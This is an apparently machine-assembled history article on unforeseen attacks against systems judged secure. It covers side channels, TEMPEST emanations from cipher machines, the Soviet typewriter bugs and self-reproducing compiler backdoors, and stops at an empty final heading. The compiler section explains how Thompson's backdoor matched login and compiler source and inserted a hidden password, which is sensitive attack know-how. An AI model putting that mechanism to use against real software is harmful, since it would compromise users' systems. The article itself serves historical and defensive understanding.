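# Unforeseen attack classes against systems believed secure, from 1943 to 2026

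## What it means to judge a system secure

A cipher, a computer or a chip is secure only against some particular kind of attacker. A threat model is the stated or assumed list of what that attacker can observe, do and want. Since the 1940s, people have repeatedly broken systems that competent reviewers had judged secure. Often they used an ability that the threat model omitted, such as picking up a stray radio signal, timing a calculation or disturbing a memory chip, and found no error in the mathematics or the program. An attack class is a family of attacks that share one underlying mechanism.

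A complete security claim has the form "no attacker with these abilities can do this". Calling a system "secure" specifies neither the abilities nor the action. A bank card's key may be safe from a thief who can only send the card commands, but not from a thief with an oscilloscope. The evidence for a security claim is usually a proof, a certificate or a record of experts failing to break the system, and it covers only the abilities that someone thought to consider.

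### The one-time pad

The one-time pad illustrates this best because its proof is complete and short. The sender and receiver share a key K, a random string of n bits that is as long as the message M. The sender computes the ciphertext C = K ⊕ M, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The receiver recovers M by computing K ⊕ C, because applying the same key twice cancels it. The telegraph engineer Gilbert Vernam patented the method in 1919, though Frank Miller seems to have invented it in 1882, according to the chapter *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset* in the textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*.

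For any n-bit message M and ciphertext C, exactly one key turns M into C, namely K = M ⊕ C. The sender picks the key uniformly from 2ⁿ possibilities, so C appears with probability 1/2ⁿ, whatever M was. With two bits, for example, the message 01 becomes 01, 00, 11 or 10 under the keys 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/4. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help an eavesdropper, because trying every key produces every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one the sender meant.

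Claude Shannon treated secrecy in this mathematical way in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) recounts that the paper grew out of a classified report Shannon had written in 1945.

The proof explicitly assumes that the key is uniformly random, stays secret and encrypts only one message. The Joy of Cryptography also lists conditions that the formal scenario leaves unstated. The attacker cannot see how many clock cycles the encryption took, how it used the processor's memory, or how much power the processor drew. If any of these conditions fails, the cipher may or may not still be secure, and finding out requires a new scenario and a new proof. In practice a physical machine has to compute the ⊕, and the proof does not cover that machine. An American cipher machine of the Second World War, built for this kind of mixing, leaked its plaintext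 as electrical signals even though the mathematics was correct.

The proof is still useful because it permanently rules out any attack that works from the ciphertext alone. An attacker would have to target the machine, the handling of keys or the people involved.

### What a certificate covers

Security certificates have the same limits. In October 2002 Windows 2000 passed an evaluation at level 4 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of computer products, according to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). The evaluators measured it against NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a set of requirements written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" facing casual or inadvertent attempts to get round the controls. NSA expressly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It assumed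 that administrators are neither careless nor malicious, that the machines are in controlled premises, and that any other system they communicate with is under the same management. The profile contains no explicit list of threats, because NSA derived the requirements from organisational policy.

NIAP allowed that users might try to bypass the controls, but still assumed a "relatively benign environment". An ordinary Windows 2000 machine on the open internet was therefore outside the terms of its certificate. The evaluation also relied on the processor and the kernel to keep programs apart. In 2018, the Spectre attack broke that separation by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions to run next.

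Some standards have a category for attacks that nobody can yet test for. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has a heading called "mitigation of other attacks". According to an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), this includes defences against attacks for which "no testable requirements are currently available". However, a laboratory can hardly fail a product on a requirement it cannot test. NIST, the US standards institute, published draft test metrics for attacks that measure a device without opening it in Schaffer (2021), *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*, and was still working on them in January 2025.

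Listing an attacker's ability doesn't guarantee that evaluators will catch the flaws it can exploit, either. Roche's *EUCLEAK* explains that the strictest vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria includes side channels and fault injection. Yet for 14 years, Infineon's security chips contained a calculation whose duration depended on a secret, and evaluators missed it in about 80 top-level evaluations.

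### Attack classes and implementation bugs

An implementation bug is a mistake that makes one piece of code or hardware depart from its design. Suppose a programmer writing a one-time pad types AND where the design calls for ⊕. An all-zero message then always encrypts to all zeros, so an eavesdropper who sees any other ciphertext learns that the message was not all zeros. The bug affects only this implementation, and correcting one line removes it.

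An attack class can work against code with no mistake in it. The designers of the block cipher IDEA meant it to resist every form of cryptanalysis publicly known at the time, and the full cipher looked very strong against the standard attacks. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, by Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, describes an attack that uses encryption times instead. IDEA multiplies 16-bit numbers modulo 2¹⁶ + 1, and zero needs special treatment, so some programs skip the multiplication when an input is zero and write in the right answer directly. The output is correct but arrives slightly sooner. An attacker records many encryption times, groups them by 16 bits of the ciphertext, and looks for the group with the lowest average. In that group the last multiplication had a zero input, which is enough to solve for 16 bits of expanded key material. Similar steps yield the rest.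 The researchers confirmed the timing difference in PGP 2.3, a widely used encryption program, on a 486 processor.

*Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) attributes designers' oversights to the division of labour. Algorithm designers, programmers and hardware engineers each make assumptions about layers that somebody else builds, and the assumptions don't always match. Cryptographers had traditionally assumed that a device exposes nothing beyond its specified inputs and outputs, but chip designers had never guaranteed this.

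Most attacks either rely on a stated assumption being broken or use something the security model left out. A sender who uses the same pad twice breaks a stated assumption, and textbooks warn against it. An eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the key, which leaves M₁ ⊕ M₂. An attacker who reads the plaintext off a power meter, by contrast, uses information that was never in the model. The difference matters for defence because an organisation can assign someone to check a stated assumption, but nobody is responsible for checking one that was never written down.

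It is not always clear whether an attack broke an assumption stated in a system's security model. A model may contain a blanket clause such as "the attacker learns nothing about the key", which any leak about the key would violate. Such a clause gives an engineer nothing to inspect, so it seems fairer to count an assumption as stated only if it names something a person could check. The judgment also concerns one system's model rather than human knowledge in general, since an effect can be in print for decades before the designers of a new processor take it into account.

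### Side channels, covert channels and faults

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that unintentionally reveals secret data. Kelsey and colleagues point out that a cipher is both a mathematical function and a concrete implementation of that function, and that cryptanalysts had traditionally attacked only the function. Besides turning an input into an output, a device takes time, draws current and radiates. In an example from Kocher and colleagues, more transistors may switch when a chip adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00, which changes the current. The effect is tiny, but an attacker who can average thousands of measurements can still use it.

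A program uses a covert channel when it deliberately passes data out along a path that nobody meant for communication. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) introduced the idea by describing a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the customer also needs to be sure that it won't send its input to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence.

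Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as the service writing a file into its owner's directory, and moves on to less obvious ones. The service can encode data in the bill. On a system that forbids reading a file while another program writes to it, the service can hold a file open or leave it closed, and a second program that tries to open the file receives one bit. With two more files as clock signals, the two programs can exchange a steady stream of bits. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and an accomplice can observe the slowdown. This channel is noisy, but a suitable code can make it reliable as long as the load has some effect on performance. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths like this last one; later usage also includes shared storage.

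Total isolation would solve the confinement problem, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed listing every channel and blocking each one, for instance by slowing the program down until its load on the machine matches what the customer specified. He thought this could work, but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage channels with little overhead, but that to close the timing channels they would have to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, at an "unreasonable performance penalty".

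In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen recalls proving "with mathematical exactitude" that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules meant to stop information flowing from higher to lower classification levels. The proof was correct, but the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained at a meeting how a highly classified program could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The US government's later evaluation criteria suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate of leakage. Millen doubted that this was strict enough, since the most valuable secret on a machine may be a 512-bit key. A channel leaking one bit per second would reveal such a key in under nine minutes.

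Fault injection means causing a device to compute wrongly, for example by disturbing its voltage, in order to learn a secret or bypass a check. Designers normally reason about what a circuit does when it works. But a wrong result can reveal information about the key that the correct result does not, and an attacker who collects enough wrong results can work backwards to the key. Kelsey and colleagues cite a fault attack on DES, the US encryption standard of the time, that needs only 50 to 200 ciphertexts and no plaintext. The attacker must be able to cause the right faults, which not every device allows.

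### RSA, block ciphers and caches

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978, is a public-key system, in which anyone can encrypt a message or check a signature but only the key's owner can decrypt or sign. The owner picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product n and an exponent e. The owner keeps secret a second exponent d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo n, gives the number back. To encrypt a message m, a sender computes mᵉ mod n. To decrypt a ciphertext c, the owner computes cᵈ mod n, and signing is the same operation applied to the message. Since d is hundreds of digits long, a simple program goes through it bit by bit, squaring at every bit and multiplying once more wherever the bit is 1, so the sequence of operations depends on d.

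Most implementations speed up the secret calculation by doing it once modulo p and once modulo q, then combining the results into the only number below n that fits both. The numbers are half as long, which makes each multiplication about four times faster, and the exponents are half as long too, so the two small calculations together take roughly a quarter as long as the big one. With toy values p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 encrypts to 4³ mod 33 = 31. Decrypting 31 gives 1 modulo 3 and 4 modulo 11, and the only number below 33 with those remainders is 4.

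A block cipher encrypts fixed-size blocks under a key that both sides share. It applies a fairly simple round function many times, with different key material each time. A single round is weak, and an attacker who knew its inputs could recover its key. The cipher's strength comes from repeating rounds, which assumes that the values between them stay hidden. In AES, the current standard, the first round starts by combining each plaintext byte X with a key byte K, then looks up the result in a fixed table S, giving S[X ⊕ K]. Each of these values depends on only one key byte. If anything about a value leaks, an attacker can test 256 candidates for that byte, move on to the next, and recover a 16-byte key in at most 4,096 tests, whereas guessing the whole key at once would take up to 2¹²⁸.

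A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. If the data is there (a hit), the processor has it within a few clock cycles. If not (a miss), the processor may have to fetch it from main memory, which can take hundreds of cycles. The program computes the same answer either way, and the specification that programmers work from omits the difference in time, but anyone with a precise clock can measure it. Programs that share a processor often share a cache, so one program can find out which parts of memory another has just used. Caches typically move data in lines of 64 bytes, and many fast AES programs use tables with four-byte entries, so each line holds sixteen entries. In the first round, each lookup uses the index X ⊕ K, where X is a plaintext byte and K is a key byte. An attacker who learns which line the lookup touched narrows X ⊕ K from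 256 possible values to 16. If the attacker also knows X, only 16 values remain for K.

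## Cipher machines that leaked their plaintext, 1943 to 1984

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy protected much of their secret teleprinter traffic with one-time tapes, a paper-tape version of the one-time pad. Bell Telephone supplied a mixer, the 131-B2, that combined the key tape with the message. In 1943 a researcher in a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab spiked each time one of these mixers stepped. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the message from them.

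Emissions like these, whether electromagnetic, electrical or acoustic, are called compromising emanations if they reveal the data a machine processes. TEMPEST is the US government's cover name for the problem. The story of the spikes comes from *TEMPEST*, a secret NSA article from 1972 that the agency partly released in 2007. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, names Jeffrey Friedman as its author. Long passages match a training lecture by Boak (1973) almost word for word, so the two are effectively one account. Boak had seen memoranda and conference reports that Bell kept from the time, so the main technical claims are fairly trustworthy.

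Bell had sold the mixer as secure and now had to tell the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, that it wasn't. Officers reportedly doubted that an enemy could exploit such tiny pulses in the field, refused to halt wartime traffic, and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cryptocenter, where staff enciphered messages. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plaintext.

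### Why the relays gave the message away

A teleprinter represents each character as five bits. The mixer handled those bits with relays, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. If an operator types A, which is 11000 in the standard teleprinter code, and the key tape supplies 01101, the mixer sends out 10101, the code for Y. Someone tapping the line learns nothing about the original letter from that output.

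However, the machine has to set relays to 11000 before it can do the mixing. Whenever a relay operates, the magnetic field around its coil grows or collapses, and its contacts give off a small pulse of radio energy. The five relays do not operate at exactly the same moment, as Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST* explains, so a listener can separate the pulses and work out which relays have moved. In the simplest case, pulses in the first two positions and silence in the other three mean A. The listener doesn't need the key, because the pulses come from the message before the machine combines it with the key. Crypto Museum now lists measures against emanations among the conditions for a secure one-time tape.

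### Shielding, filtering, masking and distance

In about six months, Bell identified three ways the signal escaped. It radiated through the air, in some cases for half a mile or more. It also passed into nearby signal, power and telephone lines and water pipes, which could carry it for a mile or more. An antenna could also detect the magnetic fields of the relay coils, though even strong fields disappear within about 30 feet.

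Bell proposed shielding the machine in metal, filtering the lines that left it, and masking the signal with electrical noise. Boak explains why each was hard. The emissions covered much of the radio spectrum, and five copies of the same machine might radiate at five different sets of frequencies. Even one machine's emissions changed from day to day as the humidity varied or its contacts became pitted. A shield or filter therefore had to block nearly every frequency, and the filter on the signal line still had to let the legitimate ciphertext through. Masking needed noise strong enough to disturb television reception and aircraft beacons.

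Bell nevertheless built a shielded and filtered mixer, the 131-A-1. Containing the signals meant practically sealing the machine, which made it overheat and left it awkward to operate and very hard to maintain. No kit could fix the Army's existing mixers in the field, so they would have had to go back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps rejected the new mixer and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. Taken literally, that zone extended only 50 feet in each direction, and Bell had just read the traffic from farther away, across Varick Street.

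After the war, work on the problem lapsed as most of the people involved returned to civilian life and the military's files were scattered or lost. In the late 1940s Ryon Page walked past the cryptocenter at Arlington Hall, heard the cipher machines inside, and wondered what an enemy could learn from the noise. His colleagues concluded that the effect would be bad, but filed the assessment away. In 1951 the CIA, experimenting with the same 131-B2, read plaintext about a quarter of a mile down the signal line, in effect rediscovering what Bell had demonstrated eight years earlier.

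Filters dealt fairly well with the signals on the lines, but the machines still radiated signals through the air. NSA's predecessor, the Armed Forces Security Agency, ordered signals-intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals would blur together, or obtain a waiver. The agency chose 200 feet as the largest zone it thought most stations could reasonably maintain, not from any measurement of how far the signals carried. It also knew that interception from that distance would be very difficult with the receivers of the day.

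### More leaks than fixes

The rediscovery prompted engineers to examine every other American cipher machine. "Everything tested radiated, and radiated rather prolifically," according to NSA. Many of the machines used rotors, wired wheels that scramble each letter and turn during the message. The voltage on the power line rose and fell with the number of rotors moving, an effect the engineers called power-line modulation, so someone watching the line could follow part of the machine's internal motion. In one respect this was worse than leaking a single message, because knowing how the rotors move can help an attacker reconstruct the key and read everything else enciphered that day.

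Sound was the next leak to be discovered, some years after Page's question. A microphone usually had to be in the same room as the machine, since even a sheet of paper between the keyboard and the microphone could spoil the recording. But an ordinary bugged telephone was good enough, and acoustic tiles helped the eavesdropper by reducing echoes. Boak describes a test on the keyboard of the KL-15, a small cipher device, in which each key had its own recognisable sound. The testers put it a few feet from the handset of a secure telephone at Fort Meade and made a usable recording from another handset about 25 miles away, even though the telephone system had encrypted and decrypted the sound on the way.

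By 1955 engineers had tried many remedies. The neatest was to make all of a teleprinter's relays operate at once, so that each character produced one spike instead of five. But the height of the spike still varied with the character, partly because the pulse was bigger when more relays moved, and analysts could still read it quickly. If the five relays were identical, the height would reveal only how many had moved, leaving up to ten possible characters. Real relays differ slightly, so the height probably narrowed the choice further, and the patterns of ordinary language would have helped analysts resolve much of the remaining ambiguity.

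A "balanced" system with ten wires was meant to make every character look the same from outside, but nobody could keep the balance accurate enough in practice. Hydraulic machinery avoided electricity altogether but was too cumbersome. Different batteries and motor generators did little to stop leaks through the power line. The engineers and analysts found new leaks faster than they could suppress the old ones, and whenever they reported another, their bosses complained that they should stop for a while and cure a few of those already known. Boak thought this was partly because finding leaks was more exciting than the drudgery of suppressing them.

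The first big success came in late 1956, when the Naval Research Laboratory reduced the signals at their source. Its circuits ran critical components at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, and at microamps of current instead of milliamps. Emissions that had theoretically been exploitable at half a mile became undetectable beyond 20 feet. NSA put the circuits into all its later cipher machines. However, communications staff worried that low voltages would be unreliable over longer cable runs, so NSA offered the older, high-voltage signalling as an option on several machines, and almost all installations lacked full suppression.

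Policy changed even more slowly. In 1958 the American military adopted a standard that equipment for classified material should not leak signals beyond 50 feet, but set no budget or deadline for meeting it. Soon afterwards testers examined the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that intelligence agencies wanted to use with their computers, and read its signals from as far away as 3,200 feet. The Department of Defense got a binding directive only in December 1964, and the NSA's rules for carrying it out took effect in June 1966.

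A shielded room was the only complete protection for the most exposed sites. These rooms were cramped and expensive (one at NSA cost $134,000), and they worked only if their users cooperated. Boak notes that the Navy had a room of similar size for its computers and left the door open most of the time.

### Evidence that others were listening

American officials had good reason to think that the Soviet Union understood the problem early. In 1954 it published standards for suppressing radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, even though teleprinters produced less interference. Concern about radio reception would hardly explain the difference. However, the standards don't show that Soviet agencies were attacking anyone.

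In 1962 an American officer in Japan was inspecting the 200-foot zone around his small cryptocenter when he found an antenna concealed under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet away. It was gone by the next day. One television aerial on the hospital roof pointed at the cryptocenter, while all the others pointed towards Tokyo. NSA's account does not establish who installed either antenna.

Searchers made more substantial finds at the US embassy in Moscow in 1964. Besides more than 40 microphones, they discovered a large metal grid in the concrete ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it. Boak reports that NSA could assure the government "with straight faces and good conscience" that the cipher operations were safe, because they were already inside shielded rooms. That assurance can't cover the whole period, because suspicious finds behind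 the Iron Curtain went back to 1953 and the campaign for shielded rooms began only around 1956.

An official damage assessment that the State Department later published found no important harm in the embassy's telegraphic traffic from 1953 to 1964. It left open whether Moscow had never obtained the information, its decision-makers had not received it, or they had avoided acting on it in any way that Americans could see. Soviet eavesdroppers did read other Western embassies' traffic in Moscow from such emissions. Their targets included messages that the British embassy had enciphered on Rockex, a one-time-tape machine that Britain and Canada used for top secret traffic. According to Crypto Museum, Rockex needed several modifications after the war because of its emanations.

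Britain was doing the same to others. Most of what is public about this comes from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a former scientist at the security service MI5. According to Crypto Museum, British eavesdroppers recorded the sound of Egypt's Hagelin cipher machines in 1956 to discover their settings, in an operation called ENGULF. The machines were mechanical and their wheel positions formed part of the key, so their noises could reveal information about the key.

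Kuhn and Anderson's *Soft Tempest* retells the French case from Wright's book. In 1960 Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community, and the prime minister wanted to know the French negotiating position. British codebreakers failed to break the French diplomatic cipher. Wright and his assistant Tony Sale then noticed a faint second signal on the enciphered traffic, built equipment to recover it, and found that it was the plaintext. The operation, STOCKADE, gave Britain access to the cipher traffic of the French embassy in London until 1963.

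Kuhn and Anderson present this as the origin of such attacks on cipher machines, but it can't have been if the Varick Street test took place 17 years earlier. The account also rests on one man's memoir. But it fits a danger Boak described, in which stray plaintext "hitchhikes" on the ciphertext and travels just as far, so an interceptor can work at leisure in a laboratory at home. Boak knew of no proven case of this against operational American traffic.

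### The embassy typewriters

In 1983 a friendly government (France, according to Crypto Museum) told the United States that it had found a Soviet bug in a teleprinter at its own embassy. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) is NSA's history of the response, Project GUNMAN. President Reagan approved the project in February 1984. NSA replaced the teleprinters, computers, copiers, cipher machines and most sensitive typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow under cover of a routine upgrade, and shipped about 11 tons of material home for inspection.

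On 23 July 1984 a technician working alone in the evening noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter and X-rayed the whole machine. Searchers eventually found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 from the Moscow embassy and three from the consulate in Leningrad. The first had reached Moscow in 1976.

A Selectric prints with a ball covered in raised characters. Each key shifts a different combination of metal latches, which tilt and rotate the ball. Soviet technicians had replaced six latches in each machine with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors inside a hollow support bar detected which magnets moved. The electronics reduced each keystroke to four bits, stored eight keystrokes, and sent them by radio in a short burst. Four bits can distinguish only 16 patterns, so the listeners probably used the statistics of language to choose between candidate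 letters. The bug exploited the same weakness as the spikes of 1943, since the text existed in the machine before any cipher could protect it. It was not strictly a compromising emanation, because the typewriter did not leak until somebody altered it.

Inspectors nearly found the bugs in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. That year a technician also examined the typewriters, but he X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply, where he expected a modification to be. The bugs then in place ran on batteries, so the power supply had not been modified. Much of the inspectors' radio equipment dated from the 1950s and could easily miss short bursts of transmission, which the Soviet designers also hid by using frequencies close to those of local television stations. In 1984 many of the searchers expected to find the bug in cipher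 equipment, and they examined the typewriters only after checking all of it.

Soviet embassies barred staff from typing classified documents on electric typewriters. Staff used manual typewriters instead, which came from Moscow in diplomatic pouches and were kept in sealed containers between uses. How much information the Americans lost remains unknown. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not establish who had used the bugged typewriters or which offices they had been in.

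## Backdoors carried by the compiler, 1974 to 2026

Project GUNMAN's inspectors found the typewriter bug by looking inside the machine. The nearest equivalent for software is to read the source code, the text that programmers write. But before a processor can run a program, a compiler must translate the source code into a binary, which consists of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. Anyone who approves a program after reading its source therefore assumes that the compiler translated it faithfully. A compiler that somebody has tampered with can produce a malicious program from clean source code.

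### The Air Force evaluation of Multics

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with Secret and Top Secret clearances to share one Pentagon computer running the Multics operating system. It offered to work with the manufacturer, Honeywell, to improve security. Honeywell at first declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough, as Karger and Schell recount in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). The two men, then Air Force officers, set out to break into Multics, succeeded, and published their methods in June 1974.

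An intruder who relies on a flaw loses access when somebody fixes it. Karger and Schell therefore looked at trap doors, now usually called backdoors, which are hidden code that lets the intruder back in. Anyone who reads the source code closely can find a trap door there. Putting it only in the binary hides it from those readers, but it disappears when somebody recompiles the program. The two officers faced this problem when they learned that programmers were about to modify and recompile a Multics routine that contained their trap door. They moved it to another routine, where it let a caller who supplied a 72-bit password read or write any word in the most protected part of the system.

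Karger and Schell's report described how an attacker could alter the PL/I compiler to insert a trap door whenever it compiled a module of the Multics supervisor, most of which was written in PL/I. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the attacker could also make it insert the same alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The trap door would then survive even if the owners recompiled the entire system from clean source. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, and thought that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a small sum.

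Paul Karger and Roger Schell did not build the compiler trap door they described in 1974, but they did test whether a manufacturer would ship a trap door without noticing. They planted one in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their published report, but nobody found it for about another year, until a security audit at General Motors turned up an odd error code. The trap door was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous.

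The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the Air Force could recompile everything, but a compiler trap door defeats this precaution. The strictest class of the US government's later evaluation criteria required developers to build new versions with a tightly controlled compiler, which helps only if the compiler was clean when the controls began.

### Thompson's three steps

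Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, read about the idea in the Air Force report and built it. He explained how in his October 1983 Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He could no longer identify the report, so he credited an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later sent him a copy.

Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. It stores its text once and uses it twice, first as instructions and then as a quotation, so it doesn't need to contain endless copies of itself. NYU's *Class 25 CS 202* (2022) gives a version in English, *Print this followed by its quotation: "Print this followed by its quotation"*. Following this instruction reproduces it in full. Thompson pointed out that such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra code.

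The next step is that a compiler's binary can retain information after it is removed from the source. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. Suppose the C compiler, which is written in C, doesn't yet handle \v. A programmer can't add a line that says "when you see \v, produce \v", because the existing compiler would reject it. Instead, the programmer writes "produce 11", compiles, and installs the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. Every compiler then built from that source translates \v correctly, although the number 11 is no longer in the source and passes only from one binary to the next. Thompson wrote that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

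Finally he combined the two. He made two additions to the compiler. When the compiler processed login, the Unix program that checks passwords, the first addition inserted a backdoor that accepted a password of Thompson's choosing. When the compiler processed its own source, the second used the self-reproducing program to insert both additions again. Thompson compiled this once, installed the binary, and deleted the additions from the source. After that, a reader could check every line of source for both login and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

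### The code itself

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Russ Cox, a programmer on Google's Go language, then asked for it and published it with annotations in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script that prepares it. The file dates from June 1975, and Cox thinks Thompson probably wrote it early that year.

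The code hooks into the part of the compiler that reads source files. After the compiler reads each line, a function called codenih (the "nih" stands for "not invented here") compares the text with a few fixed strings. One is the line in login that encrypts the user's typed password. When codenih finds it, it adds statements to the end of the line in memory, so the file on disk stays the same. If the typed password is "codenih", those statements change the values that login is about to compare so that login accepts it.

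The code identifies the compiler's own source by looking for three particular lines in order, because some of them could easily occur in other programs. It then adds a call to codenih and a call to a second function, which writes out the text of the whole backdoor at the end of the file. The backdoor stores that text as a list of numbers, one for each character. It switches itself off when a programmer asks to see the compiler's intermediate text, where the additions would show.

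Cox ran this on an emulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918. When he compiled the clean compiler source with the backdoored compiler, the result was also 12,918 bytes. He installed that, rebuilt login from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih". Cox had expected complicated analysis deep inside the compiler and was surprised to find simple text substitution.

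That simplicity also makes the backdoor fragile. If someone rewrote one of the three lines for unrelated reasons, the match would fail and the next compiler would be clean. An attacker could reduce this risk by adding more patterns. The extra 2,194 bytes were also visible, but they would alarm only someone who had a clean compiler to compare with.

### The group that installed it

Thompson's compiler spread beyond his own machine, but not outside Bell Labs. He told the 2023 conference that he had "got somebody to steal it from me, in a very controlled sense". The Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, which maintained its own version of Unix, was the recipient. According to McIlroy (2021), in the mailing-list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice*, somebody in the group noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it. The group's login program eventually acquired the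 backdoor too.

A mistake exposed the backdoored compiler, which grew by a byte each time PWB recompiled it. Thompson (2021), replying in the same thread, said that the extra byte was his bug, and that the group played with the compiler until they broke the self-reproducing part. He wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. Linderman (2021), in another reply, remembered it differently, saying that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names inside the binary and found a subroutine that appeared nowhere in the source. In another version, from NYU's notes, the backdoor vanished when the group compiled by way of an assembly listing, an intermediate step for which Thompson had disabled it.

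These accounts are compatible, since one oddity may have prompted several experiments, but they are memories of events more than 40 years earlier. The finished file also can't have grown by exactly one byte each time the compiler compiled itself. Cox notes that Unix binaries of the time always had an even length, so it would have grown by two bytes every second time. In every account, reading the source helped find the problem only by showing what was missing from it. A more careful attacker would have tested that the compiler reproduced itself exactly, as the copy that Thompson sent Cox does.

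### Tampered build tools since 2009

In August 2009 antivirus companies discovered a virus called Induc in programs written in Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. When somebody ran an infected program, the virus looked for Delphi versions 4 to 7 on the computer. According to Kaspersky Lab, if it found one, it compiled a modified version of a standard library file called SysConst. Delphi then built that library into every program the developer compiled, and those programs carried the virus to other developers. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reported that Induc did nothing except spread. Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) says it went unnoticed for several months because it was harmless. Virus Bulletin's *Win32/Induc.C* (2011) describes a later variant that put a much larger virus body, 52,736 bytes, into each program.

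Induc closely resembles Thompson's design, because the developer's source stays clean and the infection reproduces through compilation. But Induc alters a library file, not the compiler. Replacing that one file with a clean copy would disinfect a Delphi installation until somebody ran another infected program on the machine.

XcodeGhost, which appeared in 2015, was a counterfeit copy of Xcode, the software developers use to build iPhone apps. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites the security company FireEye's estimate that XcodeGhost added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2. The developers had written no malicious code themselves, and Apple had accepted the infected apps into its store. Unlike Thompson's compiler, XcodeGhost did not copy itself into new build tools, so a developer could remove it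 by installing the real Xcode and rebuilding the app. Wheeler also describes Operation ShadowHammer, which Kaspersky Lab disclosed in 2019. The attackers changed one line in the development software of at least three games companies, so that the software built a malicious library into their games in place of a similarly named Microsoft library.

Intruders at the software company SolarWinds compromised the machine that built its products. When a build of the Orion network-management software started, their implant, SUNSPOT, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. Anyone inspecting the company's source code therefore found it clean. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it to thousands of customers, including US government departments, as an ordinary update in 2020. SUNSPOT was separate from the compiler, however, and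 moving the build to a clean machine would have removed it.

A volunteer calling himself Jia Tan planted the xz backdoor of 2024 after spending more than two years becoming a maintainer of xz, which Linux distributions use to compress files. He hid machine code in files that looked like test data, and put the instructions for extracting it in a build script that he included in the release archives but not in the public source repository. On some distributions, the program that accepts remote logins loaded the resulting library, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024 after investigating why his logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mostly test versions of the big distributions. As at PWB, the discovery came from a small side effect that the attacker had failed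 to remove. The backdoor only partly matched Thompson's design, because the malicious code was in the published files for anyone who knew how to unpack it, and it did not reproduce itself.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through the JavaScript package registry npm in September 2025, reproduced by stealing developers' publishing credentials and using them to release infected versions of their other packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 infected packages. Unlike a backdoor hidden in a compiler, the worm was ordinary JavaScript that anyone reading the published package could see.

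The closest match to Thompson's full design outside Bell Labs is an anecdote from a programmer named Mike Stute, which Wheeler repeats. In Stute's story, a former graduate student had altered a compiler so that it inserted hidden messages into one program and a backdoor into login, and recompiling the compiler from source did not help. No other evidence supports the story. Cox plausibly suggests that such cases are rare because attackers have far easier methods, since almost nobody checks whether a binary matches its source or reads the packages they download.

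### Compiling twice with unrelated compilers

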